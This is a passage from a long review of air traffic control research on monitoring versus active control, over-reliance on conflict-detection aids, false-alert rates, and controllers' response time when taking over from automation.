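|---|---|---|---|---|
| Time to answer about the present | 3.2 s | 2.7 s | 3.0 s | 6.2 s |
| Time to answer about the future | 3.8 s | 4.2 s | 4.2 s | 3.8 s |
| Labels matched correctly | 64% | 52% | 43% | 37% |
| Own rating of overall awareness (out of 10) | 7.3 | 6.8 | 6.2 | 7.4 |
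| Own rating of workload (out of 10) | 3.9 | 2.4 | 6.4 | 3.0 |

Controllers took twice as long to answer questions about the present situation when they monitored heavy traffic as when they controlled it. In light traffic, monitoring made no significant difference. Willems and Truitt concluded that active participation matters for awareness in heavy traffic, and they saw the result as evidence against the hope that monitoring frees mental capacity.

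This is the study's best-known result, but it depends on three questions per controller. The analysis treated the 48 answers in each condition as if they came from 48 people rather than 16, which makes the difference look more certain than it is. Each condition also had its own traffic and questions, so a few awkward questions in the heavy monitoring run could account for part of the gap. Oddly, questions about the future showed no effect, though they also require a controller to find two aircraft on the display.

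Controllers also did worse on the matching test after monitoring. They matched fewer labels at both traffic levels, and if anything the gap was wider in light traffic, whereas the timed questions suggested a loss only in heavy traffic.

The controllers themselves noticed no loss. In heavy traffic, they rated their overall awareness higher on average when monitoring than when controlling, even though they answered most slowly when monitoring heavy traffic. The difference did not meet the study's strict threshold for significance, so the safe conclusion is that they felt no worse off. They may have been rating how comfortable the session felt, since their workload in heavy traffic was less than half as high when monitoring as when controlling.

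Supervisors might not notice either. Two supervisory controllers observed the runs but rated performance only when the controllers were controlling traffic, because a controller who is only monitoring does too little for an observer to judge. In the runs they rated, they gave controllers lower marks for awareness when traffic was heavy.

Willems and Truitt also tracked the controllers' eyes. The number and length of their glances hardly changed between controlling and monitoring. In heavy traffic, however, their gaze moved between parts of the display less predictably when they were in control. The researchers suspected that a controller with a plan looks wherever the plan requires, while someone who is only monitoring looks at whatever happens on the display. They also thought half an hour might be too short to change habits that controllers had practised for years.

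### Noticing conflicts

The monitors in the FAA runs had no conflicts to find. Metzger and Parasuraman (2001), in *The Role of the Air Traffic Controller in Future Air Traffic Management*, included conflicts in an experiment that compared active control with monitoring under free flight, at average densities of about 11 and 17 aircraft. They used the same traffic in both conditions but rearranged the routes, callsigns and sector boundaries so that controllers would not recognise it. This removes the main weakness of the FAA design, because a difference between the conditions cannot come from one set of traffic being harder.

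The paper's abstract gives a sample of 18 controllers, while an unsigned web summary, *Active Control versus Passive Monitoring in Air Traffic Control*, gives 14. Metzger and Parasuraman may have tested 18 controllers but used data from only 14 of them for part of the analysis. The summary reports that controllers missed 65.18% of potential conflicts in high traffic and 14.73% in moderate traffic. These percentages exactly match 146 and 33 misses out of 224, or 16 conflicts for each of 14 controllers, and no similar count works for 18.

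The share of missed conflicts depended on the traffic and the type of event, and did not differ significantly between controlling and monitoring. But controllers spotted conflicts later when monitoring. According to the summary, they spotted them an average of 197 seconds ahead, compared with 251 seconds when controlling. Monitors were 118 seconds later in high traffic and no later in moderate traffic. Two airliners meeting head-on would close by about 31 nautical miles in 118 seconds.

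The high-traffic result calls for caution because controllers missed about two in three conflicts, and the average detection times cover only the ones they caught. The controllers were also new to airspace without fixed routes. Metzger and Parasuraman thought practice might reduce the deficit, and mentioned that some military controllers already have experience of such airspace. Even so, this is the most direct evidence that controllers notice conflicts late when they only monitor, and the delay appeared at the traffic levels that automation is supposed to make possible.

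The effect on memory was weaker. Controllers recalled 16.7% of altitudes after controlling and 6.3% after monitoring, a difference of borderline statistical significance. They remembered positions poorly in both conditions.

In *Free Flight and the Air Traffic Controller*, Hilburn and Pekela (1999) also reported four studies in which controllers had difficulty monitoring free-flight traffic. They thought better displays might help. Some of the difficulty in free-flight studies may come from unannounced turns rather than from the loss of control. This objection applies less to the FAA study, because an expert had controlled its traffic conventionally.

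### Solving a conflict that software has found

In NASA's 2012 design, controllers solved conflicts that software had flagged. In May 2015, researchers at NASA's Ames Research Center tested how such an arrangement affects how controllers solve conflicts. After a day of training, eight retired FAA en route controllers, averaging about 25 years' experience, each ran one high-altitude sector over three days of tests.

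In one condition, the controllers worked much as controllers do today, scanning the display, pressing keys when they believed they had found a conflict, and giving instructions to solve it. In the other, the display showed no aircraft unless software was predicting a conflict, when it showed all of them and highlighted the conflicting pair. In both conditions, the controllers chose the solution themselves and had no tool for testing an instruction before giving it.

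Mercer, Gomez and colleagues measured the time from detection to the controller's instruction in *Impact of Automation Support on the Conflict Resolution Task*. Controllers gave an instruction within 30 seconds for 59% of the conflicts they found themselves and 49% of those the software found. The gap was about as wide when both aircraft were in level flight (61% against 52%) and slightly narrower when at least one was climbing or descending (43% against 36%), though far fewer conflicts involved a climb or descent.

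In *How Important is Conflict Detection to the Conflict Resolution Task?*, Mercer, Gabets and colleagues then looked at the hour-long runs without the 20-minute ones, and the gap almost disappeared, at 53% against 51%. The table gives both sets of results by the number of aircraft in the sector at the busiest point.

| Runs | Aircraft at peak | Within 30 s, controller detects | Within 30 s, software detects | Average time, controller detects | Average time, software detects |
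|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 18 | 56% | 46% | 57 s | 48 s |
| All | 22 | 64% | 51% | 49 s | 46 s |
| 60-minute only | 18 | 51% | 52% | 70 s | 47 s |
| 60-minute only | 22 | 59% | 49% | 66 s | 43 s |

On average, controllers did better with the blank screen throughout, though none of the differences was statistically significant. In the hour-long runs, they took an average of 68 seconds to solve conflicts they had found themselves and 45 seconds to solve those the software had found (p = 0.088). Controllers who found conflicts themselves could have solved more of them quickly and still had a longer average if they left some unsolved for a long time.

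When software found the conflicts, controllers dealt with most of them soon after the display came on, and seldom with less than 200 seconds left before the predicted loss of separation. Controllers who found conflicts themselves often acted later than that, apparently on purpose. Screen recordings showed that they were fitting each solution into a larger plan, and sometimes waited so that one instruction would make the next ones more effective. Mercer and colleagues describe how controllers worked when the software found the conflicts as "see and fix", with controllers learning perhaps just enough about the traffic to solve the conflict safely.

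This makes the response time hard to interpret. A controller may be slow because they have a poor picture of the traffic, or because they have a good one and can see there is time to wait. The measurement also favoured controllers who did their own detecting. Their clock started when they pressed the keys, so anyone who pressed late looked faster. Controllers with a blank screen could not tidy the aircraft labels as usual, and some found the labels overlapping when the display came back. In both conditions, controllers sometimes had to wait for an aircraft to enter their sector before they could turn it.

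Some of the shift to cruder solutions may have come from the experiment's blank screen rather than from controllers no longer detecting conflicts themselves. If a controller solved a conflict with a turn, the software stopped predicting the conflict and the display went dark while the aircraft was still off its route. Controllers could switch the display back on manually to return the aircraft to its route, but a few found this cumbersome. A change of altitude needed no such follow-up. Mercer and colleagues did not intend the blank screen for real use, and a system that kept the traffic in view would avoid the problem.

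During the hour-long runs, the controllers also answered a yes-or-no question about the traffic every three minutes. They were right about 76% of the time when they did the detecting and 72% when the software did. This difference was not significant, and guessing alone would give 50%. They took 6.1 seconds to answer when they did the detecting and 7.1 seconds when the software did, which was a significant difference. Mercer and colleagues judged the loss of awareness to be minimal. It was much smaller than the loss in the FAA study, even though these controllers spent part of each run with no traffic in view.

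The results fit the view that experienced controllers can solve conflicts they did not find themselves, but plan less when solving them. A narrow plan matters little if each conflict is isolated, but it could matter a good deal when the best solution is to move a third aircraft.

### Long, quiet monitoring

All these experiments used runs of an hour or less, so they leave out another reason to worry about monitoring. People struggle to stay attentive to a display where little happens, and they miss more as time goes on, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. According to Willems and Truitt, many studies of radar and sonar monitoring have found it, usually only after a long period such as two hours, although a 1994 study found it much sooner. The effect may also vary with the amount of traffic.

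The vigilance decrement differs from the loss of the picture in its timing. A controller who only watches and never made the decisions may have a poor picture after 20 minutes, while a lapse in vigilance can happen to someone who started the shift with a good picture. The FAA and NASA experiments provide little evidence about such lapses. The novelty of the simulations may have kept people alert. Rantanen thought the students stayed watchful because they did not trust the unfamiliar automated routes, and saw the professional controllers in the pilot study hold themselves back from taking control.

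Monitoring is also not always easy. In the FAA study, controllers rated their workload much lower when monitoring, and their ratings stayed flat over the half hour, while ratings for active control rose slightly. The NASA controllers also reported less workload when software found the conflicts, at about 1.9 on a six-point scale against 2.8. But in Metzger and Parasuraman's experiment the type of control made no significant difference to workload, and Rantanen cites a 1971 study in which controllers found it easier to control an aircraft than to monitor it. The most likely explanation is that the controllers who monitored in the FAA study had nothing to find. Searching for conflicts among aircraft that may turn at any time is hard work, even for a controller who gives no instructions.

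Low workload also carries risk. Rantanen notes that a significant number of air traffic control incidents happen in light traffic. But controllers spend many hours in light traffic, so the number of incidents alone does not show that those hours are more dangerous.

The NASA results hint that longer sessions slow controllers who have to find conflicts themselves. If the short and long runs counted equally in the averages, these controllers took about 44 seconds to solve a conflict in the 20-minute runs with 18 aircraft, and 32 seconds with 22. In the hour-long runs they took 70 and 66 seconds respectively. When software detected the conflicts, the averages stayed between 43 and 49 seconds in both short and long runs. Mercer and colleagues suggest that the longer runs were more tiring and that constant searching slowed the controllers down. Over an hour, then, searching for conflicts may tire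 controllers more than leaving detection to software. A much longer and quieter session could reverse this, because boredom takes time to build up.

Under Maastricht's plan to free controllers from monitoring routine flights, they would no longer have to concentrate for hours without a break, including at night, when they have few aircraft to watch and are probably tired. But a controller called back to the display might have to build a mental picture of the traffic from scratch.

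## Over-reliance on a conflict aid that is usually right

In most of the experiments on monitoring, the controllers had no software to find conflicts, so they had good reason to keep searching. A conflict aid takes away much of that reason. A controller who has seen an aid flag one conflict after another gains little by checking the same traffic again, and can use the time to plan ahead or coordinate with the next sector. This is efficient until the aid misses a conflict, which leaves the display looking the same as it does when there is no conflict.

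### How rarely a good aid fails

Suppose a busy sector has 60 conflicts an hour and the aid catches 99.9% of them. It would miss one in 1,000, or about one every 17 hours of work, so a controller may work several shifts without a miss. A centre with 20 such sectors open would have a miss about every 50 minutes, but the controller who meets one has probably just seen the aid catch several hundred conflicts in a row.

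Over-reliance on an aid that rarely fails is hard to study. Most one-hour simulator runs would contain no failure, so researchers either script a failure or make the aid fail far more often than a real one would. Frequent failures make people wary, so the second approach may understate how much controllers would rely on a more reliable aid.

Two habits can lead to over-reliance. One is complacency, which means checking the traffic itself too seldom. The other is automation bias, which means using the aid's output in place of evidence the controller could have gathered.

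Controllers may also treat an alert differently from the absence of one. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect Alerting Associated With a Cockpit Display* (Wickens and Colcombe, 2007) distinguishes the two responses with terms from earlier work by Meyer. *Compliance* is a person's readiness to respond when an alarm sounds, and *reliance*, in this narrow sense, is the assumption that all is well while it is silent. False alarms should weaken compliance, and misses should weaken reliance.

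### Qualified controllers with an imperfect aid

Metzger and Parasuraman (2005), in *Automation in Future Air Traffic Management*, gave experienced, fully qualified controllers a conflict aid in simulated free flight. In one experiment the aid was reliable, and the controllers performed better and had a lighter workload with it than without it. In a second experiment the aid was inaccurate, and the controllers detected one particular conflict better without it.

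That second result is direct evidence of over-reliance among professionals. The controllers could find the conflict on their own, but they were worse at finding it with an aid meant to help them. However, the result concerns a single conflict, so it doesn't show how often this would happen in ordinary work.

Rovira and Parasuraman (2007), in *Effects of Imperfect Automation Support on Air Traffic Controller (ATCO) Performance*, looked at whether the kind of error an aid makes affects how well controllers perform. With a reliable aid, controllers detected conflicts better and sooner than they did unaided. Their performance fell significantly when the aid was imperfect, and there was a marginal trend for misses to do more harm than false alarms. The controllers noticed that something was wrong, since they felt more confident of managing without the aid when it was imperfect. The researchers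 also tracked attention to aircraft that manoeuvred freely, for which the controllers were not responsible, and found no difference in eye movements.

In 2010 the pair published *Transitioning to Future Air Traffic Management*, a journal article on imperfect aids. In *Separation Management*, an FAA review, Rein, Masalonis and colleagues (2012) calculated how much the aids in that article changed certified controllers' performance compared with unaided work. They measured the change in standard deviations, where 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large.

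| Aid | Conflicts it caught | Alerts that were real | Change in performance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prone to misses | 67% | 100% | +0.07 |
| Prone to false alarms | 100% | 75% | +0.49 |

Only the second change was statistically significant. Even with the aid that missed a third of all conflicts, the controllers did about as well on average as they did unaided. This seems to clash with the 2005 finding, but an average over all conflicts can hide what happens with the few that the aid misses.

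Suppose a controller catches 90% of conflicts in time when working unaided. With an aid, the same controller catches 99% of the conflicts the aid flags but only 60% of those it misses. Out of 1,000 conflicts, the controller would miss 100 without the aid. With an aid that flags 999 of them, the controller would miss about ten. Over-reliance raises the chance of missing the one unflagged conflict from 10% to 40%, but the sector is still far safer overall. If the aid flagged only 667 conflicts, the controller would miss about 140, which is 40 more than without the aid.

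These percentages are invented and based on the assumption that the conflicts the aid misses are no more dangerous than the others. They still show that over-reliance alone is a weak reason to remove a good aid and a stronger reason to find out which conflicts it misses.

Rein and colleagues pooled 34 comparisons from 12 studies in fields such as flying, driving and baggage screening to estimate how accurate an aid must be before it starts to help. Their estimate was 65% correct, with a 95% confidence interval from 39% to 72%. An earlier review by Wickens and Dixon estimated 70%. Neither figure is a safe standard for air traffic control. Only two of the 12 studies found that an aid made people perform worse, both from the same research group, and only Rovira and Parasuraman's study tested certified controllers.

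Professionals may also come to rely on an aid that is not very accurate. For the FAA study *Separation Management Human-in-the-Loop Simulation*, Willems, Masalonis and colleagues (2016) had eight certified controllers each work a simulated high-altitude sector alone in 50-minute runs. The conflict probe's warnings always appeared on the side display, which is normally for a second controller, and in some runs they also appeared on the main radar display.

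The controllers used the probe only when its warnings were on the main display. There it more than halved the average time they took to correct a poorly chosen altitude after giving it. But the experienced controllers who observed the runs gave ratings that suggested lower situation awareness, because the participants were reacting to the probe instead of finding conflicts themselves. A set-up error had left the probe less accurate than Willems and colleagues intended, and they could analyse only six of each controller's 12 runs. The evidence for the loss of awareness is the observers' judgement rather than a measured delay, but the loss appeared even though the participants complained about the number of needless warnings.

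### Novices at four levels of automation

Arathi Sethumadhavan's doctoral research at Texas Tech University, *Effects of Levels of Automation on Air Traffic Controller Situation Awareness*, tested how the type of aid affects what happens when it fails. Sethumadhavan trained 72 people who were not professional controllers on a simple simulator and gave each person one of four kinds of automation. The first only colour-coded the aircraft's altitudes, the second highlighted possible collisions, the third recommended how to avoid them, and the fourth resolved them automatically (Wood, 2009, *Less automation better for controllers*).

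The simulation froze at random moments, and participants had to recreate the display from memory, including each aircraft's altitude, heading and destination. The group with colour-coding did far better than the other three. When the automation failed, the groups with more of it also took significantly longer to notice an impending collision. Statistical analysis linked the delay to poorer awareness of altitudes and destinations, so besides misplaced trust, these participants lacked the facts they needed to see the problem.

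Sethumadhavan expected one failure to make people more careful and ran another scenario in which the automation failed again. The groups with more automation still had lower awareness and were slower to detect the failure.

The participants with colour-coding had searched for collisions themselves from the start, so they had more practice at the task they needed to do after the failure. The others had learned the job with software doing that part and had no earlier skill to fall back on. An experienced controller has that skill and might recover faster. These results therefore apply best to trainees who learn alongside automation, and less well to the professionals that Metzger and Parasuraman tested.

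### Why an accurate detector gives mostly false alerts

A missed conflict is worse than a needless alert, so designers usually set the alert threshold low. This causes more needless alerts than most people expect, because nearly all pairs of aircraft are safe.

Suppose 1% of the aircraft pairs a detector examines are in conflict. The detector flags 95% of those and mistakenly flags 5% of the safe pairs. For 10,000 pairs, the results are as follows.

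| | Alert | No alert | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| In conflict | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| Not in conflict | 495 | 9,405 | 9,900 |
| Total | 590 | 9,410 | 10,000 |

Only 95 of the 590 alerts are real, or about 16%. In general, if *p* is the share of pairs in conflict, *h* the hit rate and *f* the false alarm rate, the share of alerts that are real is *ph* ÷ (*ph* + (1 − *p*)*f*). Even a detector that caught every conflict would raise that share only to about 17%. To make half the alerts real, designers would have to cut the false alarm rate from 5% to about 1%.

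The column for no alert shows why controllers may over-rely on the same detector. When it gives no alert, it is right 99.95% of the time. A controller who learns from experience would come to trust it when it gives no alert, and could end up seldom looking for the conflicts it misses. The controller would also come to doubt its alerts, and could respond slowly to real ones.

An overall accuracy figure doesn't show any of this. The detector in the example is right about 95% of pairs, but a device that never gave an alert would be right about 99% of them. Rein and colleagues ran into this problem with the FAA's conflict probe. Their data came from engineers who had counted every pair of aircraft that came within 25 nautical miles and 4,000 feet of each other, about 17,000 pairs in one set of Washington traffic. The probe's accuracy was above 72% when Rein and colleagues gave it credit for correctly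 giving no alert on safe pairs, and below 39% when they didn't.

Earlier warnings are more often false. Wickens and Colcombe point out that predictions further ahead are less accurate because it is less certain where the aircraft will go. A conflict probe that predicts 20 minutes ahead is therefore likely to make more errors than a short-term conflict alert that predicts two or three minutes ahead.

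### Whether controllers ignore true alerts

If controllers reacted to false alerts as the villagers did to the boy who cried wolf, they would ignore true alerts or respond to them late. US controllers had enough false alerts for this to happen. *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments* (Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai, 2008) estimated that 62% of conflict alerts in en route centres and 44% in terminal facilities were nuisances.

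In *False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system*, Wickens, Rice and colleagues (2009) tested whether frequent false alerts change how controllers respond to true ones in real traffic. They examined radar tracks around 495 conflict alerts to determine which alerts were true, whether a controller had changed an aircraft's path, and when. They found that 45% of the alerts were false, with the share ranging from 28% to 58% across centres. Centres with more false alerts also had more alerts with no response, but they found no evidence that controllers there ignored true alerts or responded to them later.

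The controllers had often changed an aircraft's path before the alert came. They were finding conflicts themselves and using the alert as a backup, so a false alert gave them little new information. This may also explain some of the false alerts, since an alert can appear for a conflict that the controller is already solving. Controllers seem to have been less well protected when a pair of aircraft had paths that were hard to picture. For those pairs, they relied more on the alert system and complied with it less.

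*Conflict Alerts and False Alerts in En-Route Air Traffic Control* (2009), a conference version of the study, reports five facilities, which is few for a comparison between them. A more important limit is that the controllers were still detecting conflicts themselves. Their immunity to false alerts depended on this, so a controller who has handed detection to software would not have it.

Wickens and Colcombe had student pilots watch a small traffic display while keeping a cursor on target. The alerting system was right 75% of the time in both of their experiments. In one, it made ten misses and ten false alarms per session of 80 aircraft, and in the other, four misses and 16 false alarms. With more false alarms, the pilots complied somewhat less with the alerts, but they judged conflicts more accurately and tracked the cursor better. Wickens and Colcombe concluded that designers are justified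 in accepting more false alarms to avoid misses. However, more than half of the aircraft in these experiments were in conflict, so even the system with more false alarms was right in 72% of its alerts. Conflicts are far rarer in real airspace, so a larger share of a similar system's alerts would be false there.

*The Impacts of Systematic False Alarms on Air Traffic Controllers' Situation Awareness* (Diack, Blundell and Li, 2024) examined all 315 short-term conflict alerts in one area of upper airspace in West Africa between January and November 2023. Three experienced controllers reviewed the alerts and judged 313 of them (99.4%) to be false. In 229 cases, only one aircraft was involved. The system had plotted it twice, once from radar and once from the position the aircraft broadcasts, and predicted a conflict between the two plots. Another 29 alerts involved no aircraft at all.

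Diack and colleagues also surveyed 26 controllers. Nineteen said they analysed each alert before acknowledging it, and seven said they suppressed the alerts because there were so many. Nineteen reported a heavier workload, and ten said their situation awareness suffered. None of the alerts led to an incident, perhaps because the controllers had other warning tools that worked accurately. The survey relies on self-reports, but it should still be taken seriously because about a quarter of the controllers admitted suppressing a last-resort warning. The US finding may hold only while a reasonable share of alerts are real.

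### Complacency or sensible sampling

When both the aid and the controller miss a conflict, an investigator will find that the controller was not checking. Researchers disagree about what this proves. The controller may have had the time and information to find the conflict and failed to look. Or the controller may have divided limited attention sensibly, checked the aid least often because it almost never fails, and been unlucky. In that case, calling the controller complacent relies on hindsight, since nobody would have criticised the same behaviour on a day when the aid worked.

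A rough calculation shows how strong the second view can be. Suppose that a conflict the aid has missed is visible on the radar for six minutes while there is still time to solve it, and that a full search of the sector takes one minute. A controller who searches every six minutes will catch every miss, but the searches take a sixth of the controller's time and, with the aid in the earlier example, about one in 167 finds a conflict. Searching every 12 minutes takes half the time and catches half the misses. A reviewer of the other half will see that the controller had not looked for several minutes, but the 12-minute interval is enough to explain those failures without any lapse.

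The right interval depends on how much harm a miss could do and how else the controller would use the time. A collision could kill hundreds of people, so 167 searches may be worth the time. But if the controller would otherwise be solving conflicts that the aid has flagged, the extra searches could reduce safety.

The same reasoning makes the case that controllers were complacent stronger for the West African system, even though 99.4% of its short-term alerts were false. The system produced about one such alert a day for the whole airspace, and looking at each one would take seconds. Suppressing them all therefore saves very little time, unless they come in bursts when traffic is heavy.

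To separate the two explanations, researchers would have to record where controllers look before the aid fails and whether they catch the failure. They could vary the aid's accuracy between groups and tell each group how accurate its aid is. Controllers who sample sensibly should check more often when the aid is less accurate and when they have little else to do. If their attention is lapsing, they should check less often as a quiet session goes on, however often the aid fails. An eye tracker could also show a controller looking straight at two converging aircraft without reacting, which no theory of sampling explains.

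No experiment described here has done all of this. Metzger and Parasuraman's main finding fits both views. Sethumadhavan's participants were still slow after they had seen the automation fail, which suggests that sensible sampling was not the only cause. But a single failure justifies only a modest increase in checking, and these novices may have lacked the skill to do better. The FAA's 2016 simulation is harder to reconcile with sensible sampling, since controllers reacted to a probe that was not very reliable. But they had good evidence of its false alarms and perhaps little of its misses.

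Asking controllers how much they trust an aid will not establish whether they rely on it too much. Hunt (2013), in *The Impact of Trajectory Prediction Uncertainty on Reliance Strategy and Trust Attitude*, used a NASA simulation in which software suggested speeds to controllers for bringing aircraft to a point on schedule. The researchers introduced errors into the wind forecasts and the predictions of aircraft performance, then compared the speeds controllers issued with those the software had suggested. Hunt found that controllers' trust in the tool was distinct from how they used it. A controller may follow a suggestion they distrust because the sector is busy, or trust a suggestion but have a better plan.

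Hunt also argues that controllers need to readjust at the start of every shift, because the accuracy of such predictions changes with the weather. An aid that is right 99.9% of the time over a year may be much less accurate on a day when the wind forecast is wrong. It would be sensible to check more often that day, and a controller who kept to the usual rate would be complacent by any definition.

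### How UK controllers check their tools

Professionals who know where an aid tends to fail can do better than check everything equally often. Procter and Rouncefield (2025), in *Trustworthy AI*, found that UK controllers learn this on the job. The researchers watched controllers at work in two operations rooms and trainees in simulators, and held discussions of about an hour each with 12 controllers and with college instructors.

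One controller said that when an aircraft needed to climb, at least half of the potential conflicts a tool displayed "were never conflicts", and that the skill lay in weeding these out. Another estimated that "90% of what [the tool] does is spot on" and remembered the kinds of situation where it had been misleading. Procter and Rouncefield call this "trust contours", meaning that a controller trusts the same tool more in some situations than in others. Controllers also share this knowledge with others on their watch, the group that works the same shifts.

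*Trust & Air Traffic Control* (Procter and Rouncefield, 2026) describes how controllers use this knowledge. They recognise unusual cases in which a tool needs checking, draw on their understanding of how it works, and compare its output with that of other tools. For example, a controller who remembers that the conflict probe relies on the stored plan has a reason to check the radar when a colleague may have been slow to update the plan. Controllers are also trained never to rely solely on a tool when making a decision.

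This evidence comes from conversations and visits, so it cannot show how often controllers fail to check. A controller who over-relied on a tool without incident would have nothing to report. The 90% figure is also one person's impression. Still, the accounts fit the US radar data, in which controllers acted before the alert and kept responding to true alerts despite false ones.

Procter and Rouncefield did this research for Project Bluebird, the developer of the agents Hawk, Falcon and Mallard. They expect that such an agent might either recommend actions for the controller to accept or reject, or control the sector while the controller supervises and steps in if necessary.

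Controllers' habit of checking should carry over more easily to an agent that only recommends actions, because they still follow the traffic and make the decisions. The instruction never to rely solely on a tool becomes much harder to follow when controllers supervise an agent that issues clearances itself. An agent running a sector with 36 aircraft, as in NASA's most automated simulation, could issue clearances faster than a person could check them.

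Controllers also need failures to learn from. A controller who handled 60 conflicts an hour with a tool that was right 90% of the time would see ten errors in less than two hours. If the tool were right 99.9% of the time, ten errors would take about 167 hours, and they might have little in common. Twenty controllers on the same watch would see ten errors between them in just over eight hours, and could learn from all ten if they noticed the errors and talked about them.

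The situations in which an agent fails can also change. A controller who had learned where Hawk tended to fail in January 2025 would have had to relearn some of this by August, after its rules changed. Controllers could study Hawk's rules, but may find it harder to predict where Falcon's evolutionary search will go wrong.

Comparing one tool with another works only if the tools can fail separately. If an agent and a conflict probe use the same stored flight plan and wind forecast, they may make the same mistake, and their agreement would give the controller false confidence. In that case, the radar display and the pilot's report are better checks.

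Procter and Rouncefield recommend agents whose behaviour is transparent to the controller, displays that help controllers judge in real time how far to trust an agent, and training in the agent's strengths and limits. Training could teach much of what controllers now learn from experience, since an instructor can show them in an afternoon the kinds of failure they might otherwise take a month or more to encounter. However, it can cover only the failures that the developers have already found.

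## Taking over from the automation with little time left

Controllers who find a conflict that the software has missed or cannot solve still have to decide how to resolve it and instruct the pilots, and the aircraft then needs time to respond. These steps take long enough that the success of an intervention can depend on how much warning the controller has.

### A time budget for a head-on conflict

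If two airliners are approaching head-on at 480 knots each, a warning three minutes before they lose separation comes when they are about 53 miles apart, and a 90-second warning when they are about 29 miles apart.

*A Methodology for Quantifying Response Times for Deconfliction Actions Through ATC Communications* divides the time taken to resolve a conflict into the controller's reaction, the pilot's response and the manoeuvre. The controller's reaction time is especially hard to measure in live traffic because operational data do not show when a controller becomes aware of a conflict.

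Simulators avoid this problem by fixing the moment when the warning appears. *Controller Response to Conflict Resolution Advisory* (Cardosi, Bürki-Cohen and colleagues, 1992) tested software that displayed one suggested manoeuvre with a conflict alert. Eight controllers from the Fort Worth en route centre worked about 68 hours of simulated traffic. They took an average of 18 seconds to notice a suggestion, read it and judge it acceptable, and individual times ranged from 3 to 71 seconds. In recordings of real radio traffic, an average of another 11 seconds passed between the start of a controller's instruction and the end of the pilot's correct reply. Cardosi and colleagues assumed that the pilot starts to move the controls by then. The two stages together averaged 29 seconds, and 95% of the combined times were 49 seconds or less.

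The turn also takes time. At 480 knots, an aircraft banked at 25 degrees (an assumed but ordinary bank angle) needs about 28 seconds to turn through 30 degrees. If only one of the two aircraft turns, it must start turning about 68 seconds before the predicted loss of separation for the pair to pass 5 miles apart. The table combines this turn with the measured response times.

| Warning before loss of separation | Distance apart at the warning | Closest approach, average response (29 s) | Closest approach, slow response (49 s) |
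|---|---|---|---|
| 180 s | 53 miles | 10.7 miles | 9.4 miles |
| 120 s | 37 miles | 6.6 miles | 5.2 miles |
| 90 s | 29 miles | 4.5 miles | 3.1 miles |

With a 90-second warning, even an average response is slightly too slow for this turn. A sharper turn would help. Turning both aircraft would also help, but it takes a second radio call.

The 18 seconds are probably not enough for a controller who has been supervising software. Cardosi's controllers were already handling the traffic and only had to accept or reject a ready-made answer. In the hour-long runs of NASA's 2015 tests, retired controllers who had to find their own solution took an average of 45 seconds to give an instruction after the software showed them a conflict. They were not always in a hurry, but a supervisor who took that long after a 90-second warning would let the two airliners pass less than 3 miles apart.

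Unusually heavy traffic also slowed the controllers in the 1992 test, as did their apparent habit of reading the suggestions only when they had a moment to spare. In an earlier test with a prototype of the same software, the average time was 13 seconds. Response time also depends on the design of the warning. In *The impact of alerting design on air traffic controllers' response*, 77 qualified controllers in Ireland responded at significantly different speeds to purely acoustic alerts and to alerts that conveyed a meaning.

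### Too early or too late

The time budget assumes the controller acts as soon as the warning comes. Under management by exception, in which automation handles routine cases and the human deals only with unusual ones, the controller first has to decide whether to take over.

Management by exception comes from business. In 1911 Frederick Taylor recommended that managers receive only condensed reports in which an assistant had already marked the exceptions. Dekker and Woods (1999), in *To Intervene or not to Intervene*, argue that designers who applied the idea to air traffic control were vague about what counts as an exception, which is the hardest part. They use "anomaly" for a departure from normal in the traffic itself, such as a predicted loss of separation, and "exception" for a judgement that whoever is handling the anomaly will not resolve it.

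In NASA's 2012 design, every new entry in the conflict list was an anomaly. The software solved most of them, but the ones that mattered to the controller were those it would get wrong. A controller who waits for proof that the software has failed uses up the time needed to act, but stepping in at once will mostly interrupt software that was about to succeed.

Dekker and Woods describe the timing of an intervention as a double bind. Early on, the controller has little evidence to justify restricting flights and often cannot tell which aircraft the problem will affect. An early intervention therefore has to cover many aircraft, which slows traffic and adds to the controller's work. Later, the controller knows which few aircraft are in trouble, but has to give them detailed instructions while the situation is already getting worse. Supervisors at the Hoogovens steelworks in the Netherlands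 faced a similar problem in the 1970s. They could not see whether the automatic controls were already correcting a fault, or how stepping in would affect the correction, and they frequently let faults grow.

### The future incident method

Because no system existed for managing air traffic by exception, Dekker, Woods and their colleagues wrote "future incidents", failures or near misses that could happen under the rules proposed for free flight, and asked practitioners to deal with them. Under those rules, pilots would do much of the work of keeping aircraft apart.

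The group consisted of four working controllers with an average of nearly 14 years' experience, an airline pilot and a flight dispatcher (who plans and follows flights for an airline). They prepared with mock pages from future handbooks. All six then gathered in front of one still picture of a radar display and received a briefing like the one at a change of shift. The researchers introduced a fault, and the group worked out a response together with no time limit, marking aircraft movements on the picture. The researchers filmed the sessions and analysed transcripts.

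In the incident the article describes in detail, an aircraft's radio fails just after the crew has reported starting a climb. Its altitude reports stop too, so nobody knows how far it has climbed above its last reported 33,000 feet. A rush-hour stream of traffic is about to cross its path. The participants disagreed about where the aircraft would go. One expected it to head for the nearest suitable airport and another for its planned approach, while the pilot doubted that the crew would continue to their home base.

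One controller proposed taking control of all incoming aircraft and spacing them 5 miles apart. Others objected that this would cause a scramble and might use twice the space needed. A second proposal let pilots manoeuvre as long as they announced each move first, but a busy controller would be overwhelmed by the announcements. The group then considered controlling only the aircraft at the front of the stream, but this would have mixed controlled and uncontrolled aircraft, and someone pointed out that it could push them into each other. A general warning to pilots seemed of little use when nobody knew what the silent aircraft would do.

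Finally one controller asked, "do we have to do anything?" Another suggested that the incoming pilots would see the silent aircraft better on their collision avoidance displays, although those displays depend on the kind of altitude reports that had just failed. The group did not agree on when to step in, how many aircraft to control or how much freedom to take from them.

Six experienced people with no time limit could not settle the matter, so lack of time cannot be the only difficulty. But the researchers asked them to explore as many developments and solutions as possible, which made them less likely to settle on one. Discussion of a still picture also cannot show how long a controller would take to act, how often the choice would be wrong or whether the aircraft would have stayed apart. The researchers chose the incidents to expose weak points, so the incidents are a poor guide to how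 often such trouble would arise.

The results also apply only partly to ground-based automation. Software that controlled the whole incoming stream could reroute it without a rush, and the controller would know where those aircraft were going, but the silent aircraft would be just as unpredictable.

Dekker and Woods claim that neither training nor experience can remove the dilemma. They did not test this by giving anyone repeated practice, but they give a reason why experience might teach the wrong lesson. A controller who steps in late gets a fright and starts stepping in earlier. The controller then can't tell whether stepping in was necessary, and so may gradually drift back to waiting.

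### What an automatic threshold changes

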